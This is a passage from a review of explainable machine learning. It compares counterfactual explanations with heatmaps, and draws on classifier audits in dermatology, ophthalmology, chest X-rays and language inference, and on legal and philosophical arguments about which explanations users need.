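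The counterfactual explanations raised participants' recommendations above those of both other groups, but did not significantly raise their expectations above those of the group that saw only the prediction. So the participants apparently didn't just come to think that the factors were better predictors. The explanations significantly raised recommendations for seven of the factors taken together, but not for degrees and job sector, which people already recommended strongly.

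The second experiment repeated this with 271 participants and gave half of them a warning. In the version for people who received explanations, they read that AI systems learn correlations, that the factors might not cause higher salaries, and that the explanations were also about correlations. This reduced their recommendations to about the level of people who saw only the prediction, but they still recommended the factors more than the control groups did. Merely learning that an AI system used a factor had made people more willing to recommend it, and the warning didn't significantly reduce that effect.

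There is good evidence that the explanations changed people's advice, because the main result appeared in both experiments. But the effect was fairly small in the first experiment, and participants had nothing at stake when they advised an imaginary friend. Neither experiment had a group that received another kind of explanation, such as a list of the most important factors, so they don't show that counterfactuals mislead people more than feature attributions do. They also didn't test images or heatmaps.

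The warning could also have been more exact, because a counterfactual explanation does describe a cause of the prediction. Tešić and Hahn didn't test a warning that directly distinguished Tom's predicted salary from his actual one, such as "Owning a plant would change the computer's guess about Tom's salary, but might not change his salary."

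## What counterfactual audits of real classifiers have found

Researchers have used counterfactual images to audit classifiers of skin lesions, eye photographs and chest X-rays. These edited images can show what a classifier responds to, but people still have to name the change and work out why the classifier learned to respond to it, and they can get either wrong.

### Five skin-cancer classifiers

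In a preprint from May 2023, later published in a journal, DeGrave and colleagues audited five classifiers:

- DeepDerm is a reproduction of a 2017 classifier whose developers called its performance "dermatologist-level".
- ModelDerm is an academic classifier from 2018. A later version received approval for use in Europe.
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps for consumers.
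- SIIM-ISIC imitates the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition.

The developers of several other prominent classifiers declined to share their models. All five classifiers performed poorly on 282 photographs from Stanford's clinics, the only test set known not to overlap with their training data.

The audit used 20,260 dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and 889 clinical photographs taken with an ordinary camera. All the images showed melanomas or harmless growths that resemble them. The researchers trained a separate generator for each classifier and image type, ten in total.

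Each generator redraws a photograph in two versions, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other instead of with the original. If a generator slightly blurs everything it draws, both versions are blurred, so nobody mistakes the blur for something the classifier uses. An existing training method sometimes changed attributes that the classifier ignored, so DeGrave and colleagues modified it so that the generator would change an attribute only if this moved the classifier's output in the intended direction.

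The researchers discarded pairs that had visible artefacts or didn't get the intended labels. Two dermatologists then independently assessed the remaining pairs, which included thousands of images, in a randomised, blinded comparison. For each pair, they chose the version that looked more like a melanoma and described the differences in their own words. The researchers associated an attribute with malignant predictions if it was stronger in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one, and used the same rule for benign predictions.

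| Attribute | Associated prediction | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Yes |
| Irregular network of pigment lines | Malignant for DeepDerm and both apps, on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Malignant, mainly for SIIM-ISIC | Yes |
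| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair | Usually benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant on clinical ones | No established use |
| Visible skin grooves | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No established use |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | No established use |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant, on clinical photographs | No established use |

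A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and both types of image, and it appeared in most pairs. It pointed towards malignancy in every case except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which were not in its training data.

In clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. It is unclear from the pictures whether the change represents a darker skin tone or dimmer lighting, because a generator may alter both together. DeGrave and colleagues argue that either would be a concern. A classifier that responds to skin tone could raise more false alarms for people with dark skin, and one that responds to lighting might do so indirectly, because camera makers have often designed their products to reproduce the colours of light skin accurately.

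The dermatologists usually agreed with the classifiers about which version looked more malignant. They agreed most with Scanoma, although other classifiers were more accurate, so a classifier whose reasons look sensible to doctors isn't necessarily the most accurate.

The counterfactual images also helped explain individual mistakes. Scanoma labelled one benign mole malignant partly because of its dark pigment and irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the research team would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons. Another false alarm by Scanoma is harder to defend because it depended partly on a lack of visible grooves in the surrounding skin. ModelDerm missed a melanoma that it might have recognised if the lesion had been paler and redder, with less hair around it.

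The number of times the dermatologists recorded an attribute is only a rough guide to how much it affects a classifier, because the count also depends on how many images the attribute is relevant to, how readily the generator changes it and how easily a dermatologist notices it. The dermatologists could record only what they could see and describe, so they may have missed patterns that have no name.

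### Recolouring 20,260 images

The dermatologists' notes don't prove that each attribute affects the classifier by itself. DeGrave and colleagues could not test most of the attributes separately, because no existing technique could reliably add, say, an irregular pigment network without changing anything else. But software can shift a whole image's colour by a formula, without a generator.

They therefore recoloured all 20,260 dermoscopic images by various amounts and ran the five classifiers on the recoloured images. Making images pinker lowered DeepDerm's malignancy score by as much as 0.17 and raised Scanoma's. Both effects were in the same direction as in the counterfactual pairs.

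This is the strongest causal evidence in the audit because it doesn't depend on a generator or on anyone's judgement. It also shows that the classifiers were responding to a tint over the whole image, which the dermatologists had described as pinker surrounding skin. A different lamp or camera setting could produce such a tint and change the prediction for the same mole.

The recolouring experiment supports the other findings only indirectly, by showing that the generators were right about the one attribute the researchers could test. It also doesn't explain how the classifiers came to depend on tint. DeGrave and colleagues suspect that the training images differed in how they were taken or processed, but didn't test this.

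### Signs that experts could and couldn't explain

A group at Google also combined counterfactual images with expert review. Three of its members wrote a commentary on the dermatology audit, Lang, Traynis and Liu's *Explaining counterfactual images* (2023), which argues that doctors' ability to identify medically meaningful features makes such audits easier. In their own study, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx, which edits one attribute at a time, to eight prediction tasks:

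- From photographs of the front of the eye, the classifiers predicted cataracts, low haemoglobin and poorly controlled blood sugar.
- From photographs of the retina, they predicted smoking, high blood pressure and sex.
- From chest X-rays, they predicted whether anything was abnormal and whether the patient was Black.

Doctors don't normally make most of these predictions from such images, so they can't assume the classifiers use the same signs they do.

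The researchers ranked attributes by how often an edit changed the predicted probability by more than 0.15. A panel of engineers, social scientists and medical specialists then discussed what each attribute was and why it might help with the prediction. The specialists were an ophthalmologist for the eye images and a radiologist for the X-rays.

StylEx found many signs that doctors already knew. Adding spoke-shaped opacities to the lens in an image raised the predicted probability of a cataract. Widening the retinal veins did the same for smoking, narrowing the arteries for high blood pressure, and enlarging the heart for an abnormal X-ray. StylEx was not programmed to look for these signs, so finding them is good evidence that it can identify attributes a classifier uses.

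Other attributes were unexpected. The next table separates the result of each edit from the panel's explanation, which nobody had tested.

| Edit | Change in the prediction | The panel's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Thicker, denser eyeliner | Low haemoglobin more likely | Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner |
| Paler edge of the eyelid | Poorly controlled blood sugar more likely | Diabetes may affect the oil glands in the eyelid |
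| Thicker pale ring around the cornea | Poorly controlled blood sugar less likely | The ring is a sign of age, and the sickest older patients had left the screening programme that supplied the images |
| More visible blood vessels behind the retina | Male sex more likely | Men and women in the dataset may differ in short-sightedness or pigmentation |
| Different X-ray exposure | Probability of an abnormality changes | Hospitals often use portable machines, whose exposure varies more, for sicker patients |

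The panel's explanation for the eyeliner is convincing, partly because thicker eyeliner also made a classifier more likely to predict that the person was female. Eyeliner has no effect on haemoglobin, so a classifier that relies on eyeliner could miss anaemia in someone who doesn't wear it.

The panel found the position of the collarbones harder to explain. When an edit raised them, the classifier became less likely to predict that the patient was Black. High collarbones are typical of X-rays taken at a hospital bedside, and Black patients in the United States have higher hospitalisation rates, so the panel would have expected the opposite. A second explanation, based on curvature of the spine, also implied the opposite effect. The panel then suggested that White patients might be overrepresented among the bedside X-rays in this dataset. That may be correct, but it needs a separate test because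 the panel suggested it after seeing the result.

For some attributes, the experts could see the image change but couldn't clearly describe or explain the change. The classifier may well use these attributes, but without a description, a hospital can't judge whether they are legitimate signs of disease or shortcuts.

Lang and colleagues say their method is for generating hypotheses and wasn't designed to establish causes. They are right to be cautious about causes in the world, but a little too cautious about causes of the classifier's prediction if each edit changed only what the experts noticed.

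### Whether doctors recognise the edits

Experts can review the edits only if the edits show something they recognise. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) tested this for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful…*. They used a diffusion model to add signs of the disease to photographs of healthy retinas and remove them from photographs of diseased ones.

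In one experiment, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw three photographs at a time, two real and one generated by a diffusion model, and had up to 20 seconds to find the generated one. They were right 36.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The ophthalmologists found 90.4% of the images generated by an older method that edits images without a diffusion model. The diffusion model did less well on cross-sectional scans of the retina, where experts identified the generated images more often than chance.

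In a second experiment, five ophthalmologists decided whether each of 20 real and 20 counterfactual photographs showed retinopathy serious enough for a referral. They were right for 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the counterfactuals, for which the right answer was the class the edit was meant to produce. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a considerable difference. The researchers had picked counterfactuals that at least six people had mistaken for real photographs, so the result applies to their most convincing images.

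When guided by the ordinary classifier alone, the diffusion model added hardly noticeable lesions to healthy retinas. The researchers therefore trained a second classifier to resist adversarial examples, because the gradients of such classifiers tend to correspond to features people can see. This classifier was less accurate, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and diseased retinas) of 74.4%, compared with 80.7% for the ordinary one. At each step, the software adjusted the second classifier's gradient to lie within a fixed angle of the ordinary classifier's gradient.

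Using the second classifier produces better pictures but weaker evidence about the ordinary classifier, because the lesions partly reflect what the second classifier responds to. The diffusion model also makes changes of its own. When turning diseased retinas into healthy ones, it removed lesions even when its only guidance came from the ordinary classifier and was weak.

The size of the edit also involved a compromise. When the software kept the counterfactual close to the original, traces of the lesions sometimes remained in a supposedly healthy retina. Allowing larger changes removed the lesions but also altered the blood vessels, which might lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that the classifier uses the shape of the vessels.

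Ilanchezian and colleagues wanted images that could help train doctors and inform patients, and the results are encouraging for that purpose. They didn't look for shortcuts, and a counterfactual that revealed one would not have scored well in their grading experiment. If a classifier relied on a mark left by a particular camera, a counterfactual that changed only the mark would explain the classifier correctly, but ophthalmologists would still give the retina the same grade.

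### Testing suspected shortcuts in text

Text makes it easier to check that an edit worked as intended. An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on the word "never" can remove it and use a simple program to confirm that it is gone. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used this kind of check to audit BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from before 2020. Ravuru and Srivastava trained them to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier work had shown that such classifiers often rely on superficial patterns, such as negative words in the second sentence or words that appear in both.

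The audit has four steps:

1. A large language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences.
2. Statistical tests select patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. This reduced 625 proposals to 10.
3. A language model rewrites pairs of sentences to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the label.
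4. The researchers run the classifier on both versions. They conclude that it uses the pattern if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

In one example, the first sentence describes temples in Nepal built in the pagoda style. The second states that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take this form because no one knows how to build it. In the rewritten second sentence, the temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". This still contradicts the first sentence, but without the words "neither" and "no".

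The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Word overlap had the largest effect. Reducing the number of words two sentences shared to two or fewer lowered the predicted probability that the first implied the second by 15 percentage points. Three patterns involving words such as "no" and "never" affected BERT but not RoBERTa. Both models had learned from the same data, so correlations in the data could not have revealed this difference.

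The remaining pattern, which neither model appeared to use, had one of the strongest correlations. When the first sentence contained a word like "always" and the second a word like "never", the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The results for RoBERTa show that they are right, but this pattern is a poor example because the test had only 27 pairs of sentences. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than for two of the patterns that the edits confirmed for BERT, so a larger test might have confirmed this one too.

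The researchers also tried the method on film reviews, where they expected no shortcuts. Words such as "superb" and "terrible" are strongly associated with the labels, but they also express the sentiment that the classifier is meant to detect. None of the 13 patterns that they could test had a significant effect on BERT. The edits had to keep a positive review positive, so they could remove "superb" but not the praise. The result suggests that BERT responds to the review's sentiment and doesn't depend on any of these groups of words.

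Edits in these tests can remove several suspected patterns at once, as the Nepal edit removed four. The method assigns the whole effect to each pattern, so the measured effects are upper limits. Counterfactual images have the same weakness. Ravuru and Srivastava ran a stricter test on a classifier of toxic comments, removing one pattern and keeping the others. Nine of the ten patterns still had a significant effect on BERT. Interjections had a significant effect only when the edits removed other patterns with them.

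A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label and 98 had removed the pattern. When the researchers retrained BERT to rely less on the confirmed patterns, its accuracy on a test designed to catch models that rely on word overlap rose from 52.4% to 65.0%. The method can find only patterns that can be written as a line of code, which excludes shortcuts based on topic or writing style.

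### Whether heatmaps would have found the same things

DeGrave and colleagues believe that heatmaps would probably have missed most of the attributes their audit found, including dark pigment, redness and the number of colours. This is plausible, since these attributes overlap or spread across the image, and they cite a supplementary figure in support. But it is an inference, because they didn't ask dermatologists to look for the same attributes in heatmaps and compare the results.

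Delzer and Bender (2026) offer a more direct comparison in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans…*, although they study how to repair classifiers, not what people learn from looking at explanations. They trained classifiers on five image datasets with known shortcuts and compared several ways to remove the shortcuts. In four of the datasets, they planted the shortcut by choosing or altering the images. The fifth, a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, has a natural shortcut, which is size. Follicles get bigger as they mature, but the correct way to judge their stage is to count the layers of cells around them.

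Each planted shortcut had two versions of the data, with 1,000 images each. In the even version, 98% of the images in each class had the shortcut value assigned to that class. For example, 98% of smiling faces had a bold watermark and 98% of the others had a faint one. In the uneven version, half the images in one class had each value, while 98% of the images in the other class had the same value. Each group of exceptions to the 98% pattern contained only ten images, two of them in the validation set, which researchers use to choose settings.

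The counterfactual method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, retrains the classifier on counterfactuals that changed only the shortcut, as in the repair test that Bender, Herrmann and colleagues used. It makes the images with their smooth counterfactual explorer and needs a teacher who knows the correct labels. For example, if making the watermark bolder changes the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling", the teacher sees that the face is still serious, so the image goes into the training data with the label "not smiling".

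The other methods require labels showing which training images contain the shortcut. Two of them, deep feature reweighting and group distributionally robust optimisation, use the labels to give the rare groups more influence in training. Two others find the direction in the network's internal features that represents the shortcut, then remove it or penalise the classifier for responding to it. When nobody has labelled the shortcut, spectral relevance analysis can help. It makes a heatmap for every image and groups similar heatmaps, so that a person can look for groups in which the classifier relies on something suspicious.

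In the next table, accuracy is the average over the four combinations of class and shortcut. The "best other method" had the true shortcut labels. The last column shows whether the researchers could get good enough labels from heatmaps instead.

| Data and shortcut | Before repair | Best other method | Counterfactual method | Usable labels from heatmaps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness (even) | 51.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% | Yes |
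| Squares, background brightness (uneven) | 68.1% | 92.4% | 91.5% | Yes |
| Smiles, boldness of a watermark (even) | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% | Yes, but poor |
| Smiles, boldness of a watermark (uneven) | 59.4% | 80.5% | 86.6% | No |
| Blond hair, gender (even) | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% | No |
| Blond hair, gender (uneven) | 76.2% | 78.6% | 87.2% | No |
| Tissue samples, hospital's colour cast (even) | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% | No |
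| Tissue samples, hospital's colour cast (uneven) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% | Yes |

The counterfactual method was the best in six of the nine cases. Against methods that had to use labels from heatmaps, it was the best in four of the five cases where those labels were usable. But it didn't help with the uneven tissue samples, where accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The best method there was deep feature reweighting, which doesn't use explanations once it has the labels.

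Heatmaps worked well for the squares, where the shortcut was simple, but were much less reliable for the faces. Individual heatmaps clearly highlighted the watermark, but every face had one, and the shortcut was its boldness. In the even version, only 20% of the images the researchers sorted into the group "not smiling, bold watermark" belonged there. Automatic grouping rarely worked for any dataset, so the researchers usually had to pick the groups by eye, knowing what they were looking for. An auditor who didn't know the shortcut would probably do worse.

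Some of the heatmaps' apparent failures may have revealed shortcuts that the classifiers were using but nobody had planted. For blond hair, the heatmaps tended to form groups by background colour instead of gender, and for the tissue samples they separated out images with a black bar across part of the picture. Delzer and Bender suspect that the background colour was correlated with the labels by accident, and they found that the black bar appeared in only one class. The comparison did not count finding these shortcuts as a success for heatmaps.

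The comparison favours the counterfactual method in other ways too. The method's teacher was a second classifier, which the researchers trained on balanced data without the shortcut to stand in for a human expert. They also used this teacher's judgements to decide when to stop retraining, whereas for the other methods they had to rely on a validation set with two images from each rare group. Delzer and Bender show that having so few images made the choice of settings for those methods unreliable. Bender helped develop both the counterfactual method and the software that makes its images.

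The method's advantage therefore depends on a teacher who is nearly always right, which in a hospital would have to be someone like a pathologist. The software made four counterfactuals for each image, so even a dataset of 1,000 images would give the pathologist up to 4,000 pictures to judge.

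## Arguments about which explanation users need

A pathologist judging thousands of counterfactual images to help repair a classifier has different questions from a doctor looking at one patient's result or an applicant refused a loan. Researchers have made several arguments about which explanation suits each of these people. Most of the arguments favour counterfactuals but rely on premises that hold for only some users.

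### Why this and not that?

The best-known argument for counterfactuals starts from how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications and concluded that people who ask why an event P happened usually want to know why it happened instead of some other event Q. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil.

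People usually ask for an explanation when something surprises them, which means they already had another outcome in mind. A good answer cites a difference between the two outcomes. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If a user asks why it labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, it is enough to answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning eyes, wings or stingers. A counterfactual explanation seems to give this kind of answer, because it shows a change that would have produced the other outcome. Browne and Swift say it embodies Miller's principles of everyday explanation.

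It can be hard to find out which foil the user has in mind. Miller gives the example of someone who asks why Elizabeth opened a door and learns that she felt hot. This answer helps if the questioner expected her to leave the door closed, but not if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because feeling hot would explain either action. The foil is obvious when a classifier has only two classes, but with 200 bird species, a search that accepts any change of label returns whichever species is easiest to reach, which may not be the one the birdwatcher was thinking of. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that people often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations, which differ when there are more than two classes, and argues that the foil should reflect the user's own reasoning. A bird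 app can ask which species the user expected. Miller warns that asking may not be feasible elsewhere, and suggests that software could sometimes infer the foil from gestures or eye movements.

Having only two classes causes a different problem. According to Lipton, a specific foil makes an explanation shorter, but explaining "P rather than not-P" means giving all the causes of P. For a two-class classifier, "Why malignant rather than benign?" has that form. The counterfactual that answers it is short because the search minimises a distance, which may not identify the cause the user cares about.

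Some contrastive questions are about two objects or two times, rather than a change to one input. Miller cites the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber for this distinction. For example, an applicant may ask why the bank refused her but approved her neighbour, or a patient may ask why an app called the same mole benign in March and malignant in June. Answering these questions requires comparing two real inputs, or two versions of the app, because the nearest counterfactual to one input may not include the difference that mattered.

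Other questions are about mechanism. Later in Miller's example, the user asks why the program concluded that the animal had eight legs instead of six, and the program highlights the legs it counted. The question is contrastive, but the highlighting that answers it is close to a heatmap. A counterfactual, such as a picture of a six-legged spider, wouldn't answer it. The user then asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs. The answer refers to the training data, which neither a heatmap nor a counterfactual shows.

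Heatmaps can also be contrastive, as SCOUT's maps of similar birds are. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that users may misread a heatmap unless they know which comparison it makes. Highlighted fur may help explain why a classifier chose "husky" over "Shih Tzu" but be irrelevant to why it chose "dog" over "cat". Elisha and colleagues also propose testing contrastive maps by blacking out the highlighted pixels in steps and tracking the gap between the two classes' probabilities. If people need contrastive explanations, developers could provide contrastive heatmaps, each labelled with the comparison it makes.

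Not all philosophers accept that explanations are contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some questions come from plain curiosity and have no hidden foil. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites David-Hillel Ruben, who also has doubts and thinks traditional theories of explanation could handle contrasts anyway. The paper argues for contrastive explanations partly on practical grounds, which hold even if Ruben is right. Such explanations concern one decision, so they are easier to produce than a complete account of the model.

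### Understanding, contesting and changing a decision

Wachter and colleagues propose that an explanation should help a person affected by a decision understand why it was reached, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a different result in future. None of these purposes requires knowledge of the model's internal logic. They therefore recommend giving people counterfactuals for all automated decisions, favourable or not, even where the law doesn't require it.

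They wrote this in 2017, when they believed that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, contained no binding right to an explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the regulation gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions. The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, according to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The court held that an explanation must enable the customer to challenge the decision and that a complex formula is not enough. It added that it could be sufficient to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

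That is close to a counterfactual explanation, so the ruling supports much of the original proposal. But the court also requires companies to make clear which personal data they used. A counterfactual includes only the data it changes, so it doesn't show the customer what else the company considered.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, give the most detailed reply to the idea that counterfactuals meet people's needs. They identify four assumptions that often fail:

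- **Changing a feature corresponds to an action.** Someone who needs a higher income might change jobs or wait for a raise. If the model also uses length of employment, changing jobs can lead to another refusal, while waiting improves both features and may make a smaller raise sufficient.
- **The training data provide a common scale for all features.** One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the same job, while a competitor's data make it $10,000.
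- **The decision is separate from the rest of a person's life.** Advice to stay in a job is of little use to someone who is leaving it for better health insurance.
- **The model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes.** In a monotonic model, going further in the recommended direction never hurts. But a model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have spent five. The bank may also retrain the model before the applicant returns, and it decides on an interest rate as well as on approval.

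The choice of scale can change the advice. Suppose an applicant could get a loan either by earning $8,000 more or by staying in the same job for another year. On the first lender's scale, the raise is equivalent to 1.6 years in the job, so the nearest counterfactual is to wait, but on the competitor's scale it is equivalent to only 0.8 years, so the nearest counterfactual is to earn more. Neither scale measures which change would be easier for this applicant.

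Barocas and colleagues also worry that counterfactuals could hide discrimination. When Wachter and colleagues explained the predicted grades of law students, their search was allowed to change race, and this revealed that the network used it. A search for practical advice would hold race fixed, since students can't change it, and might produce a counterfactual about exam scores instead. That could help a student improve the result, but the student could also wrongly believe that it depended only on things within their control, and so not see a reason to contest it.

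United States credit law instead requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, in practice no more than four. An official interpretation suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who barely passed. If a lender's score is the sum of points for each factor, comparing with all applicants picks the same factors as choosing the most negative Shapley values with those applicants as the baseline. Feature attributions therefore resemble a kind of explanation the law already accepts.

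Barocas and colleagues see principal reasons as a justification and counterfactuals as guidance. An applicant refused mainly because of a past bankruptcy may want to know that this was the main reason, even if an extra $5,000 of income would have led to approval.

Better guidance also has drawbacks. To recommend a suitable action, a lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, so an explanation meant to increase the applicant's autonomy would reduce their privacy. Choosing what to disclose also gives the lender power, and it could pick a counterfactual that leads to the most profitable interest rate. Showing applicants many counterfactuals would let them choose for themselves, but enough counterfactuals would reveal the model, which companies usually want to keep secret.

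Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, try to fix some of these problems by adding information to the counterfactual. They imagine a 32-year-old whose bank advises her to increase her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that being two years older won't matter and that saving more than $14,000 won't hurt, but the counterfactual doesn't support either assumption.

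They propose that the bank check such assumptions and print the results on a card. The advice on one card, for a simple model trained on German credit data, is to save 100 marks. According to the card, this will work as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and housing doesn't matter but a change of job might. The card thus lists what must stay the same, which an ordinary counterfactual leaves out.

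Günther and colleagues also prove that a counterfactual is uninformative, in a mathematical sense, if it holds only at a single point. It is informative only if the new decision holds throughout some region around the counterfactual, or if the same change works for people similar to the applicant.

The cards address the assumption that models are monotonic well, and they help with side effects, but they can't protect an applicant if the bank retrains its model. For that case, Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise that the bank must honour even if its model has changed.

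### Guessing why a region matters

A common criticism of heatmaps is that viewers have to supply the reason themselves. Günther and colleagues quote a 2021 article on medical AI by Ghassemi and colleagues, who object that explainability "relies on humans to decide what a given explanation might mean". A dermatologist who sees a bright patch over a mole will probably think of pigment or an irregular border, because dermatologists look for those, but the classifier may be responding to a tint from the camera.

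Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, make a more general version of this argument. They compare explanations to statistics such as the mean, which are useful only if people know what question they answer. Counterfactuals pass this test because they answer the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" Feature attributions, including Grad-CAM, are supposed to show which features are important, but different methods give very different answers for the same prediction, so they can't all measure the same thing. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with computability. Several definitions of computability turned out to be equivalent, which is a good reason to think they captured the idea.

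The argument shows that "importance" is too vague, but not that every heatmap lacks a clear meaning. A gradient map shows how much the score would change if one pixel changed slightly, although few users want to know that. Counterfactual methods also give different results from one another, depending on the distance measure and the generator. These differences are less damaging because anyone with access to the model can check each counterfactual by running the model on it.

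The best defence of heatmaps is that some users only need to know which part of an image influenced the model's output. A developer who suspects that an X-ray classifier relies on the hospital's label in the corner of the image only has to check whether the heatmap highlights that corner. A radiologist whose software reports a possible lung nodule may just want to know where to look, and can then judge the spot without knowing why the software flagged it.

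A heatmap also has the advantage of not needing a generator. Users see the original photograph, so they can't mistake a generator's unwanted changes for the classifier's reasons. Heatmaps also avoid the failure of one StylEx generator, which could draw only healthy retinas.

However, heatmaps are better for finding faults than for ruling them out. A heatmap that highlights the wrong place gives the developer a reason to investigate, but when it highlights the lesion, the classifier may still depend on a tint that covers the whole photograph. Some heatmap methods are also misleading even though they use no generator, because they trace the edges in the photograph regardless of what the classifier has learned.

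### Does a true counterfactual give understanding?

A counterfactual counts as an explanation by some philosophical standards. Miller quotes David Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. One true statement about what would have changed a prediction meets that standard.

Wachter and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to say that a fact explains someone's belief if the person would not hold the belief without that fact. An applicant's low income can therefore explain a model's prediction that they won't repay.

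Understanding a model seems to require more than a single counterfactual. Miller cites the psychologist Fritz Heider, who thought that people look for explanations to form a stable picture of something, which they can use for prediction and control. A single counterfactual only lets someone predict what the model would do with one altered input. As Bordt and colleagues point out, it doesn't necessarily show what would have to change for anyone else. Günther and colleagues' theorem about regions is a mathematical version of the same concern.

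Chou and colleagues object more strongly. They reviewed counterfactual methods that work with any model and concluded that these methods lack a basis in causal theory, report spurious correlations and so can't give people causal understanding. This objection is fair if someone wants to understand why people repay loans or develop melanoma, but it goes too far when applied to explanations of the model, because the model's output does depend on its input and an auditor can test how.

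They make a stronger argument when they say that counterfactuals show how to get a different prediction rather than why the model made the current one. Under the OR rule, for example, the smallest counterfactual doesn't show that dark pigment alone would have been enough for a malignant prediction.

Having to guess why a heatmap highlights a region may even help people learn. Miller cites Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo's work on how trying to explain something can improve a person's understanding even if their explanation is wrong. This might apply to a developer who can think of several reasons for a bright patch and test each one. A doctor with another patient waiting has no time to do that, and a patient usually has no access to the classifier.

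### Using both together

If heatmaps and counterfactuals answer different questions, users might benefit from both. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes systems that let people ask both why a model made a decision and why it didn't make a different one. By asking about many inputs, users can gradually form a more accurate idea of how the model behaves.

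With images, users can start with a heatmap and then check it with a counterfactual. If the heatmap is bright over some hairs beside a mole, a counterfactual image without the hairs can test whether the classifier uses them.

The case for combining answers to "why" and "why not" is strongest when the first lists every fixing set and the second lists every altering set. A heatmap doesn't identify a fixing set, so pairing a heatmap with a counterfactual doesn't give the user both lists.

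Agreement between a counterfactual and a heatmap can also be misleading. MaskDiME and several similar methods use a heatmap to limit where they edit an image. If the resulting counterfactual changes the region that a heatmap highlights, this is partly because the method could not edit elsewhere. The match is better evidence if the counterfactual method could edit the whole image.

Explanations may also conflict. In credit decisions, for example, LIME and DiCE identified different features as the most important. A user who doesn't know what each method measures can't tell whether one is wrong or both correctly measure different things.

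### Developers, clinicians, regulators and people affected

Bordt and colleagues recommend asking which specific questions people can answer with a method, instead of whether it makes a model "interpretable". On this view, which explanation is needed depends on who is asking.

Developers looking for shortcuts need ideas to test. Heatmaps can suggest shortcuts that occupy a separate part of the image, and counterfactuals can suggest ones that involve tint, texture or other overlapping attributes. Bordt and colleagues think explanations will mainly help such experts, but they make an exception for counterfactuals, which people can interpret without special training. They also warn against assuming that explanations reliably detect spurious correlations, so finding nothing suspicious doesn't show that a classifier is free of shortcuts.

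A clinician judging one case wants to know whether to rely on the model's result. Günther and colleagues use a model that predicts heart disease to show how a feature attribution can mislead that clinician. In a plot of patients similar to one patient, the SHAP value for age rises with age, so a clinician would probably conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk if they were older. But raising the patient's age and keeping everything else the same lowers the predicted risk, because age also affects the SHAP values of other features.

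Their card for doctors also shows the range of changes in the prediction when age varies, so it combines an attribution with a set of what-if results. This helps the doctor understand the model, but it doesn't show whether the diagnosis is correct. Bordt and colleagues doubt that any single explanation could capture something as broad as trust. To decide whether to trust the model, the doctor also needs to know how often it is wrong about similar patients.

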